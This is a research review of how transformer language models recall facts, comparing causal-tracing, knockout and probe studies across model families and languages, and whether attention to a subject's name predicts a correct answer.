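In the broadest comparison, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they ran three tests at the last subject token, using 100 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly.

The first was causal tracing of the attention and MLP sublayers. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, early MLPs had the largest effect, as in the earlier tracing of GPT-2 XL. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, early attention sublayers stood out instead, and the effect was concentrated in the fourth of 28 layers. The same was true of a DeepSeek distillation of that model, made by training it further on the outputs of DeepSeek's own reasoning model. A DeepSeek distillation of a Llama model showed no clear contribution from attention, so the pattern seems to come from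 the Qwen base and to survive further training.

The second test, severing, gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored the vector at the last subject token but held either the attention or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. If early attention drives recall in Qwen, holding the attention outputs at those values should have removed much of the recovery. The table shows how much of the recovery disappeared when they severed the layers with the most concentrated effects.

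| Model | MLPs severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek distillation of Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84% | 0% |

Severing attention had the least effect in the two models where attention had stood out before. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a severed attention sublayer by other routes, but cannot bypass a severed MLP this way because an MLP works on each position separately. They conclude that severing underestimates the importance of attention.

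For the third test, Choe and colleagues zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers. They measured the effect with a version of the attributes rate that also counts tokens close in meaning to the words in the Wikipedia paragraphs. Zeroing the early MLP outputs lowered this rate sharply in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, as did zeroing the early attention outputs in the two Qwen-based models. They consider this test more reliable than severing and conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

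The third test is good evidence that these models need early attention, but not that early attention stores the facts. Suppose an early head supplies information about which entity the name refers to, and the MLPs after it turn this information into facts. Restoring the head's output would give those MLPs a clean input, so the answer would recover. Severing attention would change little if the restored vector already contained the entity's identity, but severing the MLPs would do great damage. Zeroing the head's output from the start would leave the MLPs with little information to turn into facts. This would explain all three results even if the attention weights stored no facts.

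One control is partial evidence against the idea that early attention gathers the tokens of a name. Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with 100 prompts whose subject was a single token, so there were no other name tokens to gather, and the Qwen models still relied on early attention. The control isn't conclusive, because a head can also attend to its own position.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a weaker version of the pattern in Qwen2.5 7B. They traced this model, Llama 3 8B and two diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. In all four, the main effect at the last subject token came from MLPs in the early to middle layers. Early attention had a secondary effect in Qwen and in Dream, one of the diffusion models. Dream's developers started its training from Qwen2.5's weights, which is another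 sign that the pattern is inherited.

Park and Jo also found a second site in all four models, at the answer position in the upper layers, where attention dominated. A Qwen model can therefore use attention in early layers to process the name and again in much later layers to bring information to the answer position. Choe and colleagues tested only the last subject token, so their results don't contradict a later peak at the answer position.

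A model's family is only a rough guide to the pattern. GPT-2 Large also showed a strong effect of early attention, and the DeepSeek distillation of Qwen2.5 7B gave inconsistent results. Llama 3.2 3B showed no clear attention effect in the tracing, yet zeroing its early attention caused a clear drop. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of heads, use of grouped-query attention and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B (336 heads) and Qwen2.5 14B (1,920 heads) both relied on early attention, while GPT-2 XL (1,200 heads) relied on MLPs.

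### Other languages

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on the same 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. They blocked attention from the prediction position to the subject in windows of six of the model's 28 layers. The answer's probability fell mainly when the window was in layers 10 to 20, and the pattern was very similar for English and the other languages. The paper gives the same range for the relation tokens.

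The languages also seem to share heads. For each relation, Meng Lu and colleagues found the five heads that mattered most in English and disabled them on prompts in other languages. Disabling them did substantial damage on prompts the model had answered correctly, but had little effect on those it had answered wrongly.

A transfer in the usual layers doesn't guarantee the right output, because the model may still have to translate the answer. When the model answered non-English prompts correctly, the logit lens showed that the English answer became the top-ranked one around layer 21, and the answer in the prompt's language overtook it only in the last layers. The model answered 21.3% of these prompts correctly. In 21.7% of the failures, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21, but the model didn't output the correct answer in the prompt's language.

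Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied three multilingual models: XGLM with 32 layers, EuroLLM with 42, and mT5. In mT5, a 24-layer encoder reads the prompt, and a 24-layer decoder produces the answer while attending to the encoder's final vectors. The researchers tested English and up to ten other languages, blocking attention in windows that covered 18% of the layers.

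In XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, information from the subject reached the last token mainly in later layers, and in mT5 only after layer 15 of the decoder. In GPT-2 XL, information from the other prompt tokens arrived before the subject's, but the pattern was less clear in these three models. XGLM's dependence on the other tokens was strongest in early layers but lasted until the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, this dependence peaked in early layers and again in later ones.

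In a GPT-type model, the subject's peak might come late because the vector at "Tower" is still changing from layer to layer, and heads at "of" can use it better once it contains enough facts. That can't explain the delay in mT5, whose decoder takes in the subject only after layer 15 even though it has the finished vectors from its first layer onwards.

The last token's vector may first have to take in what kind of answer is needed. Fierro and colleagues tested this by moving that vector from one prompt to another. If the vector from "The capital of France is" is inserted into "The language spoken in Germany is" and the model answers "Berlin", the vector already specified a capital but did not yet contain "Paris". This happened at some layers in all three models. In XGLM and EuroLLM, information about the relation reached the last token before information about the output language, while in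 mT5 both arrived at about the same layers, starting around layer 15.

The models also differed in which components produced the answer. In English, attention outputs at the last token usually produced it before the MLPs did, as in GPT-2 XL. In most other languages, the MLPs of XGLM and EuroLLM often produced it when no earlier attention output had. Direct logit attribution of the heads would therefore miss more of the process in those languages, even if the heads carried as much information about the subject as they do in English.

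### Phrases, facts and reasoning

GPT-2 XL seems to transfer information to the last token in earlier layers when it completes memorised text than when it recalls facts. A small causal-tracing experiment compared about 40 prompts, including strings such as ".co.uk", stock phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", and facts such as the capital of Wales. Information moved from the corrupted token to the last token at roughly layers 10 to 15 for memorised text and roughly layer 30 of 48 for facts. With the three types separated, the ranges were layers 7 to 13 for strings, 15 to 22 for English phrases and 25 to 35 for facts.

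The same difference was only faintly visible in the attention weights averaged over heads, because the first token received most of the attention. It was clear in some individual heads, which had more spikes for facts from around layer 30 onward.

The phrases were also easier for the model, and that alone could shift the transfer. The distance between the corrupted token and the end of the prompt also differed, though a few spot checks suggested this mattered little. Because the prompts were few and all written by hand, the experiment is better evidence that the task can change where the transfer happens than of the exact layers involved.

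Results from larger models give some support to the idea that the attention heads that matter for memorised text are in early layers. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) looked for such heads across several domains. Most were in the early to middle layers of both Pythia 12B and OLMo2 13B, but OLMo2 also had a number of them in later layers.

The length of the answer also matters. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used a trained version of the logit lens to find the layer at which the right answer became readable. Single-token answers first became readable at layer 15 in Pythia 6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. For longer answers, the first token became readable at layer 25 in both models. These results measure readability, not attention, but they are a good reason to plot short and long answers separately.

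The layer pattern can change when the subject is shown in an image. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found an early site at the subject's tokens and a middle-to-late site at the last token in every text model it tested. In LLaVA models, which connect an image encoder to an existing language model, only the later site was active when an image supplied the subject. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B had both sites. Activity at the last token in middle-to-late layers therefore doesn't show that the usual lookup took place earlier at the subject's tokens.

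In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) compared each head's attention at the last token on 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. The experiments use only Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has 28 layers, although the abstract also mentions Llama 3 and Mistral. About 74% of the heads had a consistent profile: 239 favoured recall, 219 favoured reasoning and 125 were mixed. The recall heads were mostly in shallower layers and attended narrowly to entity names.

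These preferences are correlations between prompt type and a head's behaviour, and the prompts differ in more than the need for recall. Some of the reasoning prompts were puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, which require working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences. These puzzles are much longer than a recall prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" and contain no famous entity. A head could favour the recall prompts because of either difference.

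The layer results are also inconsistent. The text places recall in layers 0 to 6 and reasoning in layers 17 to 27, but the list of consistently specialised layers includes layers 17, 19 and 25 for recall and only layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning.

Fartale and colleagues tested their selection by disabling the components they had identified. Disabling the recall components cut accuracy by 15% on recall and about 2% on reasoning, and disabling the reasoning components showed roughly the reverse pattern. With 30 prompts of each kind, 15% is four or five answers. The intervention also combined layers, heads and neurons, so we can't tell whether the shallow heads were responsible. The study therefore doesn't overturn the evidence that information moves from the subject tokens in later layers.

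### How subject attention forms during training

Zucchet and colleagues tracked attention to names while training a model with eight layers and 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The sentences always gave the name and the type of attribute before the attribute itself, so predicting the attribute tested recall.

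The model first learned how common each answer was overall, such as which cities appeared most often as birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued before it learned facts about individuals. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

Zucchet and colleagues measured attention from the position just before the attribute to the tokens of the name, both averaged over the heads and broken down by layer. This attention was low in the first phase of training, when the model was learning the general frequencies of attribute values and needed only the type of attribute to do so. It then rose throughout the plateau, while accuracy on individual facts was still close to zero. The heads therefore began to attend to the subject before the model had learned much about it, which is another reason not to treat subject attention as a sign of knowledge.

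Attention within the name emerged in the same small model, but at a different depth and time. In the first layer, attention from the name's last token to its earlier tokens emerged within a few hundred training steps.

An experiment supports the idea that the attention helps the model learn. Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention weights at several stages of training, then trained a fresh copy that had to use those weights in place of its own. With weights saved after the plateau, the copy learned without a plateau. Weights from steps 500 and 1,000 slowed learning more than weights from an untrained model did, presumably because they directed attention to the type of attribute and away from the name.

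Zucchet and colleagues argue that an error in the answer can correct how the model processes the name only if attention connects the two positions. However, the swap replaced all attention in the model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of attention from the prediction position to the subject. They describe their analysis of the attention weights as purely correlational and note that it ignores what the heads output.

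*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports a related result for models that continue pretraining on new facts. The share of mover heads, which carry information towards the answer, grew from almost nothing while the share of relation heads fell, and then both levelled off. The heads that extract attributes were in the middle to deeper layers, so the later position of extraction seems to develop during training here too.

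### Comparing the depths

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the length of the summed contribution from the subject to the last token in Llama 3 8B and found large values in the middle layers. This is the most direct measurement of what the heads write from the subject.

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each attention sublayer of GPT-J raised the log-probability of the answer at the last position. For seven of eight kinds of fact, the largest increases came from layers 26 and 27, the model's last two, and most of the next largest came from layers 7 to 10. Neither group is in the middle of the model, but the measure includes attention to every token, so the early group may reflect attention to the relation. Like direct logit attribution, the measure also favours late layers.

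Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. They corrupted the subject, then restored the output of these expert blocks at the last position. Restoring the block in layer 44 of 48 was most effective in Qwen3 30B, while in Mixtral the most effective block was around layers 19 to 21 of 32. These blocks process information after attention has delivered it, so the results indicate only indirectly which layer it arrives in.

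The first table covers effects at the prediction position. Words stand in for numbers where a study gives no exact range.

| Study | Model | Layers | Measure | Relative depth of main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 48 | Knockout of attention to the subject | Middle to upper |
| Meng Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | Knockout of attention to the subject | 0.36–0.71 |
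| Fierro and colleagues | XGLM, EuroLLM | 32, 42 | Knockout of attention to the subject | Later layers |
| Fierro and colleagues | mT5 (decoder) | 24 | Knockout of attention to the subject | Above 0.63 |
| *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* | Llama 3 8B | 32 | Length of the summed contribution from the subject | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | Pythia 2.8B | 32 | Direct effect of the main head | 0.50 |
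| He and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 36 | Removing attention to a name the model has to copy | Just above 0.5, and near the end |
| Tracing of facts | GPT-2 XL | 48 | Restoring states at the last token | 0.52–0.73 |
| Tracing of memorised text | GPT-2 XL | 48 | Restoring states at the last token | 0.15–0.46 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-J | 28 | Gain in log-probability from attention to all tokens | 0.25–0.36 and 0.93–0.96 |
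| Yuetian Lu and colleagues | Qwen3 30B | 48 | Restoring expert blocks | 0.92 |
| Yuetian Lu and colleagues | Mixtral | 32 | Restoring expert blocks | 0.59–0.66 |

The second table covers effects within the subject, at its last token.

| Study | Model | Layers | Measure | Relative depth of main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 48 | Restoring the vector | 0.31 |
| Choe and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | Restoring MLP outputs | Early |
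| Choe and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | Restoring attention outputs | About 0.1 |
| Park and Jo | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 32, 28 | Restoring MLP outputs | Early to middle |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Small model trained on biographies | 8 | Attention to the rest of the name | First layer |

For ordinary facts, most studies that isolate information from the subject find that it reaches the prediction position in the middle of the model or later. The effects within the subject's name come earlier. This order holds across several model families and languages, but the exact depths are hard to compare. For example, a window of six layers covers a fifth of Llama 3.2 3B, so the range found for that model could easily be off by a few layers at either end.

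"Middle or later" is therefore a safer description than any single number. A more precise comparison would apply the same knockout to the same facts in each model, with windows covering the same share of the layers. Running it on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B would show whether the difference that Choe and colleagues found at the subject also affects the transfer to the answer.

### Larger and closed models

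The models in these two tables are small by current standards. The two largest, Mixtral and Qwen3 30B, use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the study of them didn't measure attention. It isn't known whether the transfer keeps its relative depth as models grow. If it happens at layer 16 of a 32-layer model, it could happen at layer 40 of an 80-layer model, or stay near layer 16 if the lookup takes about the same number of steps. The Qwen2.5 models that Choe and colleagues used have between 24 and 48 layers and would be good for testing this, but their tests on those models concern the last subject token.

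Subject attention is also harder to plot across layers in some newer designs. In Qwen3.6-27B, only every fourth of the 64 layers has standard attention, so the plot would have 16 points. The other layers have no such attention weights but can still move information between positions, so part of the transfer could happen there. An ordinary knockout would neither show nor block that part.

Outside researchers can't make these measurements on closed models because they don't have access to the attention weights. Developers can, as the study of heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows, but that study didn't trace factual recall. It is still not known whether the strongest closed models have a middle-layer peak in subject attention.

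## Whether attention to the subject predicts a correct answer

Subject attention can peak in the same layer on two prompts but be much stronger on one. For example, the main head might give "The Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.6 and the name of an obscure lighthouse 0.1. If answers are more likely to be wrong when subject attention is weak, we could use attention to flag doubtful answers in a single run, without looking up the correct ones.

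### A probe on the attention weights

Most later work on this idea builds on Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who treat a question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in" has one constraint, the player's name, which is also the subject. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two, the author and the publication dates. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 10 datasets containing over 40,000 prompts.

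They first sorted birth-year questions by the total length of the contributions from the player's name, added over all layers. Accuracy rose with this total. They then trained a probe that uses only the attention weights from the prediction position to the name. For each head, it takes the largest weight on any of the name's tokens, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers for the 7B model and 80 × 64 = 5,120 for the 70B model. A logistic regression turns these into a probability that the answer is correct:

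$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_{l,h} w^{l,h} A^{l,h}$$

The probe has a separate coefficient $w^{l,h}$ for each head, and a penalty on large coefficients pushes those of unhelpful heads to zero. This removes the need to choose between the head maximum and the head sum. The sum gives every head the same coefficient, while the probe can give nonzero coefficients to only a few heads, including negative ones for heads that attend more to the subject when the answer is wrong.

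However, the probe no longer measures only how much attention the subject gets. If one head attends more to French names and the model is usually right about French speakers, the probe can predict correct answers by detecting French names. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the subject gets more attention overall when the model answers correctly.

The table shows AUROC for Llama 2 7B, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Confidence" is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and "popularity" is the number of site links on the subject's Wikidata page. Popularity was not available for the last three datasets.

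| Question | Correct answers | Attention weights | Contribution lengths | Confidence | Popularity | Weights and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's birth year | 18% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Football team's founding year | 13% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Film's director | 58% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Song's performer | 22% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
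| Citizenship | 63% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.51 | – | 0.76 |
| Headquarters | 61% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | – | 0.84 |
| Mother tongue | 48% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | – | 0.98 |

Attention to the subject clearly predicts whether the answer is correct, but usually no better than the model's confidence does. Across the three models and seven datasets, confidence had the higher AUROC in 14 of 21 cases and attention in six, all six about citizenship or mother tongue. Sometimes the model was confident but wrong and gave the name almost no attention, which helps explain why combining attention with confidence usually worked best.

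When a prompt sets two constraints, the probe can also estimate which one the answer fails to meet, whereas confidence is a single number for the whole answer. When asked for a word with a given first and last letter, the 7B model got the first letter right 93% of the time and the last letter 23% of the time. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 for the first letter and 0.62 for the last.

In the 7B and 13B models, the probe predicted errors about as well from attention weights in the first half of the layers as from those in all layers on most datasets. In the 70B model, the later layers added some information. Stopping the smaller models halfway would save half the running time on questions they are going to get wrong. By about the middle of these models, attention to the subject already differs when the answer will be wrong. This is consistent with the transfer of information from the subject being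 under way by then, but the test always included the earliest layers, so it can't show that the middle layers supply the signal.

### Weights compared with contribution lengths

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained the probe on the length of each head's contribution instead of its attention weight. The results were mixed, although their appendix describes the weights as the better input. In the 21 cases with one constraint, lengths had the higher AUROC in eight and weights in two, with 11 ties. In the nine cases with two constraints, weights had the higher AUROC in seven. When they trained a single probe on all seven one-constraint datasets, weights had the higher AUROC in 13 of the 21 cases and lengths in two. Most of the differences were only a few hundredths.

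Despite this near-tie, weights and lengths can still give different layer curves. If one head always writes vectors ten times as long as another's, the probe on weights can make up for it by giving that head a larger coefficient. Only variation within a head, from one name to the next, can then give lengths an advantage. A layer curve that simply sums over heads doesn't correct for the difference between heads. Neither weights nor lengths include the vector's direction, so neither can distinguish a head that writes the right birth year from one that writes the player's team.

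### How the model recognises a name

The directions for unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 suggest why a model would attend less to a name when it's about to make a mistake. They found these directions with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They also found directions for known names, and both kinds work for players, films, songs and cities. In Gemma 2 2B, the directions that best separated known from unknown names appeared by about layer 9 of 26, well before the heads in layers 18 and 20 that extract facts.

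Adding the "unknown" direction to the vector at a name's last token made later heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew it. Adding the "known" direction increased their attention. Similar changes occurred in the upper layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the "unknown" direction had a smaller effect in the 9B model. The heads compute their keys from the subject's vector, so a vector containing the "unknown" direction probably produces a key that matches their queries less well.

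But a model can recognise a name without being able to recall the requested fact. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B normally refused to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player. After Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "known" direction, it gave a made-up one. The direction that raises attention to a name can therefore also make the model more likely to answer when it has no fact to extract.

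Adding the "unknown" direction instead made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. These added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so the directions may have much less influence at their normal strength.

### Fine-tuning on little-known facts

Attention to the subject can also fall when the model does have the fact. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, studied how this can happen when developers fine-tune a model on questions and answers. Their theory uses a transformer with one layer and one head that reads two tokens, a subject $s$ and a prompt token $p$ for the type of question. They define the salience of a fact as

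$$S(s, r, a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\, \phi(s)$$

where $\phi$ is a token's embedding and $a$ is the right answer. Salience measures how strongly the subject alone points to the answer, and in their model it grows as pretraining repeats the fact.

In this construction, the model answers wrongly if its attention to the subject is at or below $d/S$, where $S$ is the fact's salience and $d$ is a constant. With $d = 1$, the model needs attention above 0.1 to recall a fact with a salience of 10, and above 0.5 for a fact with a salience of 2. At or below the threshold, the value matrix still stores the fact, but the prompt token dominates the output and the model makes a generic guess, such as "actor" for any question about an occupation.

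Fine-tuning can cause such a drop. For each training example, Ghosal and colleagues define the relevance of the subject, $s_{\text{rel}}$, as how far its value vector would move the output towards the right answer. They define $p_{\text{rel}}$ the same way for the prompt token. The update to the matrix that sets the attention is then proportional to

$$(s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}})\left(\phi(s)\phi(p)^\top - \phi(p)\phi(p)^\top\right)$$

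The subject of a little-known fact is only weakly associated with the answer, so the first bracket tends to be negative. The update then lowers attention to the subject and raises attention to the prompt token. The term $\phi(p)\phi(p)^\top$ does not depend on the subject, so it affects every question of the same type. Training on the occupations of obscure people can therefore make the model attend less to the names of famous people too.

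Ghosal and colleagues tested this on real models with questions about countries, sports and occupations. For training, they chose only questions with the answers "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and divided them into a popular half and an obscure half. For example, one half asks what sport Matty Blair plays, and the other asks what sport Patrick Edema plays. Both halves had the same types of question and the same answers. The test questions all had other answers, so guessing one of those three couldn't help.

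Test accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular half, 37.4% after training on the obscure half, and 20.1% for the original model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the popular half also attended significantly more to the subject tokens. The accuracy gap was small for the most popular fifth of the test subjects and grew as less popular subjects were added, which the theory predicts for facts with low salience.

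The theory doesn't establish that lower attention caused the lower accuracy in the real model, because fine-tuning can also change the MLPs and value matrices. One could test this by running the model trained on obscure facts with the other model's attention weights and measuring how much of the 7-point gap disappears.

### How widely the heads spread their attention

A more recent method doesn't look at the subject at all. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how widely each head spreads its attention over all tokens:

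$$1 - \sum_j \alpha_j^2$$

The spread of a head's attention can be measured as one minus the sum of its squared attention weights. A head that gives one token 0.9 and another 0.1 scores 0.18, while a head that gives ten tokens 0.1 each scores 0.90. The formula equals the trace of the softmax's Jacobian, which measures how easily a small change in the softmax's inputs would shift the weights. Ostmeier and colleagues reason that training stabilizes the heads that support well-learned facts, so widely spread attention should accompany errors. Across five checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, the spread fell on the trivia questions the model was learning, by 0.0035 more than on the others.

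They averaged this score over all heads, without training, and tested it on five models and five datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.736, compared with 0.685 for the best of six other untrained scores. Results varied greatly between models. The AUROC was 0.80 to 0.82 in three Qwen3 models but 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B, little better than guessing. Yet a trained probe with one coefficient per head reached 0.879 on trivia questions in Llama 3.1 8B, so the model's heads evidently contain useful information that a plain average loses.

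Unlike this Llama model, the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer. Harder questions may lead to longer reasoning, which gives each head more tokens to spread its attention over. Part of the strong result for Qwen3 could therefore come from the length of the reasoning.

The most predictive layers had an average relative depth between 0.33 and 0.57, which Ostmeier and colleagues interpret as a concentration in the middle. The average is weak evidence of that, because layers spread evenly through the model would also average about 0.5. In another test, they started with the last layer and added earlier ones in blocks of five. Performance levelled off well before they included every layer, so the later layers hold much of the same information as the earlier ones.

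These results can't confirm a middle-layer peak in subject attention, because a head that gives 0.9 of its attention to the subject and a head that gives 0.9 to the first token get almost the same score, although the second may be idle. The results do raise the possibility that a probe on subject attention partly detects how focused the heads are in general. Adding the spread of attention as a second input to that probe would test this.

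### Popularity as a common cause

The main objection to a direct link between attention and correctness is that a subject's popularity could increase both. Famous names appear more often in training data, so a model recognises them, attends to them more and answers more questions about them correctly. Suppose a test has 100 famous subjects, each with a subject attention of 0.5, and 100 obscure ones, each with 0.2. The model answers correctly for 80 of the famous subjects and 20 of the obscure ones. Attention is constant within each group, so it can't predict which answers in that group are correct. Over all 200 prompts, however, its AUROC is 0.80, about the same as the real probe's on several datasets.

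Attention to the subject correlates strongly with the subject's popularity. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 4,022 basketball players with at least 15 site links and fitted a regression on half of them to predict popularity from the attention weights alone. On the other half, the rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65 in all three Llama 2 models.

Their results are also evidence that popularity isn't the whole explanation. Attention predicted errors better than popularity did on all four datasets with popularity data, in each of three models. For film directors in the 70B model, attention scored 0.73 and popularity scored 0.55.

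A count of site links is only a rough measure of a model's familiarity with a name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared Wikipedia page views with the probability that each of 22 models gives to an entity's name. The correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Attention could therefore predict correct answers better than a popularity count simply because it better measures how familiar the name is to that particular model.

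Comparing two models on the same questions holds a subject's public popularity constant. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with pairs of Llama 2 models and found that when the larger model attended relatively more to a player's name, it was often the only one to answer correctly. But the larger model may also have learned more about that player, so familiarity may still differ between the models.

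*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* offers the strongest evidence for the objection. It divides Llama 3 8B's errors into two kinds. Associated errors draw on a real connection with the subject, such as the answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, and unassociated errors have little to do with the subject. The table shows how well a probe on subject attention and a count of Wikipedia page views separate correct answers from each kind of error.

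| Correct answers compared with | Subject attention | Page views |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Associated errors | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Page views can't be used to tell associated errors from correct answers, so the subjects in the two groups must be similarly popular. Using attention to the subject to tell these two groups apart works hardly better than chance.

However, this result is partly due to how the researchers sorted the errors. They blocked attention to the subject and classed an error as associated if the output changed more than it did for the average correct answer. This rule selects associated errors that depend on subject attention, so they are hard to distinguish from correct answers by that attention. It also makes unassociated errors easy to distinguish.

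Still, as in the Chicago example, a head can attend strongly to the subject and extract the wrong city, and the mistake doesn't show up in the amount of attention. Among answers about roughly the most popular third of subjects, 14% were errors of this kind, 34% were unassociated errors and 52% were correct. A simple first test would be to run the attention probe only on answers about these subjects, which would hold popularity roughly constant.

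### Holding popularity fixed

A regression can separate attention from other influences if it includes them as variables. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) includes length in this way. It measures the share of attention on a false claim in ten models, then relates that share to both the correctness of the answer and the number of tokens in the claim. A study of factual recall also needs to control for length, since rare names tend to split into more tokens. It should include the subject's popularity too, and ideally the model's familiarity with the name.

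The control has to be specific to each model. *Beyond Questions*, a test of how much models know about entities, found that GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.242 for obscure entities to 0.387 for popular ones, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed between 0.06 and 0.08. The popularity of the answer matters too, because a model can guess a common answer without knowing the fact. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) measures an answer's popularity by the number of verified facts that lead to it, and notes that this count measures something different from text frequency or page views.

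A stricter design asks several questions about each subject and compares the ones the model gets right with the ones it gets wrong. For subject $s$ and relation $r$, one could fit

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = \beta A_{s,r} + u_s + v_r$$

The constant $u_s$ accounts for everything about the subject that stays the same across questions, including its popularity and the length of its name. The constant $v_r$ accounts for the difficulty of the relation. If $\beta$ is still clearly positive, attention predicts correctness beyond what these two constants explain.

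With this design, the test would also no longer detect whether the model recognises the subject, only whether the question makes the heads attend to its name. If "The Eiffel Tower" opens every prompt, the vector at "Tower" is the same each time, and so are the keys that the heads compute from it. Any difference in attention has to come from the query at the prediction position or from competition with the other tokens.

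Some facts about a subject are also better known than others, and $u_s$ doesn't correct for this. The tower's country appears in far more texts than the name of the engineer who drew its first sketch. Comparing two wordings of the same question, one that the model answers correctly and one that it doesn't, would hold the subject, the fact and the correct answer constant.

When a model answers correctly under one wording of a prompt but not another, one could raise each head's attention to the subject in the failed wording to its level in the successful one. If this restores the right answer, the lack of attention caused the error. He et al. recovered almost all the lost answers this way when Qwen3-8B-Base had to copy a name from the prompt, but factual recall also depends on the information the heads read from the subject. If the answer stays wrong, the low attention was probably a symptom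 of another problem, such as a query for the wrong kind of fact.
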